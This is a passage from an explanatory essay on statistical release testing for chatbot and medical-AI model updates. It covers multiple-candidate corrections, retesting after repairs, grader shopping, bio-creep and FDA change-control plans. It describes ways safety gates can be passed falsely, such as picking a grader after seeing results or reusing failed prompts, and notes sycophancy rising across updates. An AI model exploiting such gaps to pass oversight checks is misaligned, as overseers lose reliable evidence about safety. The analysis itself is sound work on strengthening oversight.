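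Zhang and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 100 harmful candidates and 2,048 prompts. Each candidate was truly 2.05 points worse than the incumbent on one score, which exceeded the margin of 2 points. When the developer could release any candidate that passed at the 5% level, 97.5% of trials ended in a harmful release. Dividing the 5% by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. The simulation gave the candidates independent errors. Real candidates from one training run, tested on the same prompts, would tend to pass or fail together, so the uncorrected rate would be lower.

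Testing only the best-looking candidate doesn't avoid the problem if the developer picked that candidate using the release prompts. Suppose 20 candidates are all truly 2 points worse on sycophancy. In the running example, with 2,000 prompts and independent errors, the best of the 20 estimates will be a regression of only about 0.7 points on average, which is below the cutoff of 0.84. Although the developer runs only one formal test, the chance of a false pass is 64%.

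In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) measured how often this kind of selection misleads people. The study covered 76 real datasets and medical prediction tasks, plus 1,400 synthetic ones, and used small classifiers for tabular data, not language models. A simple rule picked the best of up to 173 candidate updates on a set of labeled examples and accepted it if it beat the current model on those same examples. Sunaryono then checked each accepted update on data set aside at the start. Depending on the collection of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the current model. That share was 38% to 64% when the apparent gain was half a point or less, and at most 4% when the gain was above 2 points.

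His alternative, BRIDGE, splits the labeled examples into three parts, picks the best candidate on two of them and scores it on the third, repeating this until it has scored on each part once. It then resamples the combined results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if the gain exceeds half a point in at least about 95% of the resamples. Between 0% and 1.7% of the updates it accepted were false improvements.

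Most of that benefit seems to come from separating the choice of a candidate from its evaluation. Other rules that did this, such as keeping back some examples for a final test, had rates of 0% to 3%. BRIDGE also doesn't guarantee anything about the model it releases, because after deciding to accept, it chooses again using all the examples. And it tests for improvement in one overall metric, so an update could pass while getting worse on some behavior.

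### Valid ways to test several candidates

Zhang and colleagues describe three procedures that keep the chance of a false release at or below 5%.

The simplest approach is to choose a candidate using *development data*, prompts that the developer uses only for building and comparing candidates. The developer can try any number of candidates on this data, then freezes one and tests it once on fresh release prompts at the full 5% level. This works only if nothing about the release prompts influenced the choice, and it provides no fallback if that candidate fails.

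A developer who wants to test several candidates can instead divide the 5% among them. With 20 candidates, every behavior of every candidate gets a test at 0.25%. There is no further division by 30 for the behaviors. The developer can then release any candidate that passes, including the one with the best release-test scores. The shares needn't be equal, so a favorite could get 4% and four others 0.25% each, but the developer has to fix them in advance. The cost in prompts grows slowly:

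| Candidates | Chance of a false release if uncorrected | Level for each candidate | Prompts per behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 4,240 |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 5,760 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 6,970 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.05% | 8,310 |

The second column assumes that candidates are independent and that each passes 5% of the time. The last column gives the number of prompts needed for a particular unchanged candidate to pass all 30 tests 80% of the time. All the candidates can answer the same prompts, but running 100 models on them still takes a lot of compute.

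The remaining procedure tests candidates in a fixed order, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The developer may release any candidate that passed before that point. This procedure is valid for the same reason as testing behaviors in a fixed order. Both it and the division of the 5% apply *Learn then Test*, a framework by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues for choosing among settings of a prediction system while limiting the risk of a bad choice. The order has to come from development data, and a poor order can stop testing before it reaches good candidates. For blends of an old and a new model, a natural order starts with the mildest change and moves toward the full update.

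The best procedure depends on how well the developer can tell from the development data which candidates are acceptable. If the developer has five unchanged candidates and 4,240 prompts per behavior, choosing one in advance gives an 82% chance of a release. Testing them in a frozen order gives the same 82%, because no later candidate can be certified unless the first one passes, but it may also certify a later one that the developer likes better. If the developer divides the 5% level by five, each candidate has only a 33% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 33% if they all pass or fail together and 86% if they are independent. Dividing the level makes more sense when the developer can't tell in advance which candidates are acceptable.

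### Repairing a candidate and testing it again

When a developer fixes a failed update and tests it again, Zhang and colleagues count this as a new attempt, which needs either new data or a plan for repeated testing written down beforehand.

One reason is that each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. These chances add up over five attempts just as they do over five candidates, even if the prompts are fresh each time.

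Reusing the prompts is worse, because the team now knows which ones went wrong. Suppose the candidate alone shows sycophancy on 130 of the 2,000 prompts and the incumbent alone on 70, a regression of 3 points. The team adds the 130 failures to the training data, and the next version answers 50 of them well. The measured regression falls to half a point, and the new candidate passes. But the model may have learned little more than how to answer those 50 prompts. If so, its true rate of sycophancy on similar prompts has hardly changed, and the 5% limit no longer holds because the test no longer measures that rate.

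Studying the failures still helps with repairs. The developer can treat the used release prompts as development data and draw new ones for the next test. In their experiment with handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues reused the first version's test images for the second, so they described the second version's results as exploratory and not as a new certification.

The developer can make the 5% limit cover all attempts together by splitting it in advance, for example into 4% for the first attempt and 1% for one retry. A team that expects many retries would do better to improve its development tests, so that bad candidates rarely reach the release test.

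Switching to a different grader after a failure also counts as another try. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee, ICML 2026) proposes a procedure for reviewing safety updates to public-facing chatbots. The procedure compares the old and new models on a fixed set of safety prompts, using a grader the developer has declared, and gives a verdict of release, block or escalate. It also produces a short record of the paired counts, the assumptions about the grader and comparisons with human labels.

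Han and colleagues applied it to ten pairs of models with 12 different graders, and the statistical test came out against the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. Replacing that test with another paired test changed the result in only one of 96 comparisons. Replacing the grader could matter far more. For one pair of models, none of the 12 graders led to a block, while for another, 11 of them did. A developer who could pick the grader after seeing the results could therefore get many updates through. Five people also labeled 300 of the cases, and their labels showed that some graders gave consistent results but gave reviewers little information about safety. Declaring the grader in advance prevents developers from choosing one based on the results, but they also have to check that the grader is good.

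### Ten small losses

Suppose a developer releases ten updates in a year, and each is truly 1.5 points worse on sycophancy than the one before. Every update is within the 2-point margin, so none is a false release, but by the end of the year the model is 15 points worse.

More data makes it easier for a series of small regressions to pass. With 2,000 prompts, a 1.5-point regression passes the sycophancy test only 17% of the time, so ten passes in a row would be extremely unlikely. With 100,000 prompts, it passes more than 99.9% of the time, because the sample is large enough to show that the regression is smaller than the 2-point margin. Correcting the 5% level for multiple tests doesn't help, because the level limits how often tests pass regressions that reach the margin, and these regressions are all below it.

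Such a steady decline requires something that pushes the behavior in the same direction with every update. If a behavior is as likely to improve as to get worse, gains and losses partly cancel, and the release test blocks the largest losses. But training signals can persist across updates. A developer who keeps rewarding answers that users like, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up data, could increase sycophancy a little with each release.

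### Bio-creep

Medical statisticians call this problem *bio-creep*. A new drug is approved after a trial shows that it is not much worse than an existing one, and the next drug is then compared with the new one. After several rounds, the latest drug may be much worse than the first.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied repeated updates to diagnostic software, which a company can update far more often than a drug. They simulated a company that proposes a new model at every time step. They measured each model's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

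In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Every step was acceptable, but after two steps the model was worse on both. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Feng and colleagues compared several approval policies over 200 steps of the first simulation and 100 of the second, with 50 runs of each. These are the average final sensitivities:

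| Policy | Steady decline | Ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved model | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing with the latest model allowed bio-creep, and the software ended 7 points below where it started, although the margin was 5 points. Comparing with the original prevented that but did not protect later gains. Once the software had become much better than the original, almost any proposal could pass, and in the second simulation this policy approved about 43 models over 100 steps, including many during the declines. Only the comparison with every approved model did well in both simulations.

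That policy also required the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 steps to stay at or below 0.2. Starting a test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test is more than 15 steps old. Statisticians call this kind of scheme *alpha-investing*. In a variant by Feng and colleagues, the allowance also grows whenever a new model proves better than the previous best.

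This protection can lower average performance when updates really are good. In a simulation where each proposed update was 4 points better than the current model on both measures, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under the strict policy, 77.1% when proposals were compared with the latest model, and 79.0% when every proposal was approved. All three policies ended at about 80%, so the strict policy mainly delayed the gains.

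It can also fail if conditions change. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the models shift over time, the policy approved models that looked better for a while but were worse on average, and it did worse than never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such error limits hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Chatbot users change what they ask all the time. A developer can keep the prompt distribution fixed to allow comparison, but the results will then describe actual use less and less well.

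### Stopping the drift

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could compare every release with a fixed reference model or limit the total loss across releases. They haven't tested either approach, but the running example gives a rough idea of the drawbacks.

With a *fixed reference*, the developer keeps an old release, such as January's, and requires each candidate to be less than 2 points worse than both that release and the incumbent. The candidate must pass both sets of tests, so each test can run at the full 5% level. But if the incumbent is already 1.5 points worse than the January release on sycophancy, an update that changes nothing has only a 17% chance of passing the comparison with that release. The developer will then usually have to repair the old loss before releasing anything, which may be the right outcome but will frustrate a team whose update is harmless.

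A wider margin for the reference avoids some of this. With a 4-point margin, the same update would pass that sycophancy test 97% of the time, and a later release could be 4 or more points worse than the January model only through a false pass. The comparison also gets noisier as the models disagree on more prompts.

Feng and colleagues show in simulations that gains from earlier updates also need protection. To protect them, the developer can either update the reference after a clear improvement or compare each candidate with every earlier release. With ten earlier releases and 30 behaviors, the second option requires a candidate to pass all 300 tests.

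A *cumulative margin budget* sets a total loss that the developer will tolerate over a period and divides it among the updates. If the total is 2 points over ten updates, each update gets a margin of 0.2 points. Cutting the margin to a tenth multiplies the required prompts by 100, so each behavior would need 424,000 prompts instead of 4,240. The developer could instead count each update's upper confidence bound against the total. But with 2,000 prompts, the upper bound for an unchanged behavior averages 1.16 points, so ten updates that changed nothing would add up to nearly 12 points. A direct comparison with the reference includes the noise only once, so it is the better choice as long as the old model can still be run.

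*Spending alpha over time* deals with the other problem, the accumulation of false releases. A developer who tests 12 harmful candidates a year at 5% each has up to a 46% chance of releasing at least one if the results are independent. Dividing the 5% equally among the 12 monthly tests gives each a level of 0.42% and raises the requirement from 4,240 to 6,540 prompts per behavior. If the number of releases is open-ended, the developer can halve the level each time, starting at 2.5%. The total then never exceeds 5%, but the tenth release needs about 10,150 prompts per behavior, and the requirement keeps growing.

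Feng and colleagues concluded that no automatic policy can limit errors forever without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that human experts could review the system thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. A chatbot developer would probably need such reviews more often, since its models change much faster than most medical software.

### What the FDA asks of AI device updates

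A *predetermined change control plan* describes the future updates a manufacturer intends to make to an AI medical device. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) is nonbinding guidance on what such a plan should contain.

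The 2024 text addresses most of the problems above. The plan should compare each modified device with both the original version and the last modified one, which guards against bio-creep. It should state the acceptance criteria and statistical tests beforehand, and the manufacturer should describe the cumulative impact of all planned changes. Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the update. A manufacturer that wants to reuse test data should explain how it will keep its developers from learning too much about them. The manufacturer should also explain how it will check that a gain in one area, such as sensitivity, doesn't come with an unacceptable loss in another.

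If an update misses the criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record it and not make the change. The manufacturer may rerun the test, however, if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan itself. This is sensible when, say, a scanner was faulty, but it also gives the manufacturer a reason to look for an excuse after every failure but not after a pass. The guidance leaves the manufacturer to propose the margins, error levels and number of attempts.

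But the FDA reviews those choices before the first update, and the manufacturer can't loosen them alone. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a change that can't meet the plan's methods or acceptance criteria needs a new submission. A chatbot developer that writes its own release rule can rewrite it after a failure, unless someone outside the team has the power to refuse.
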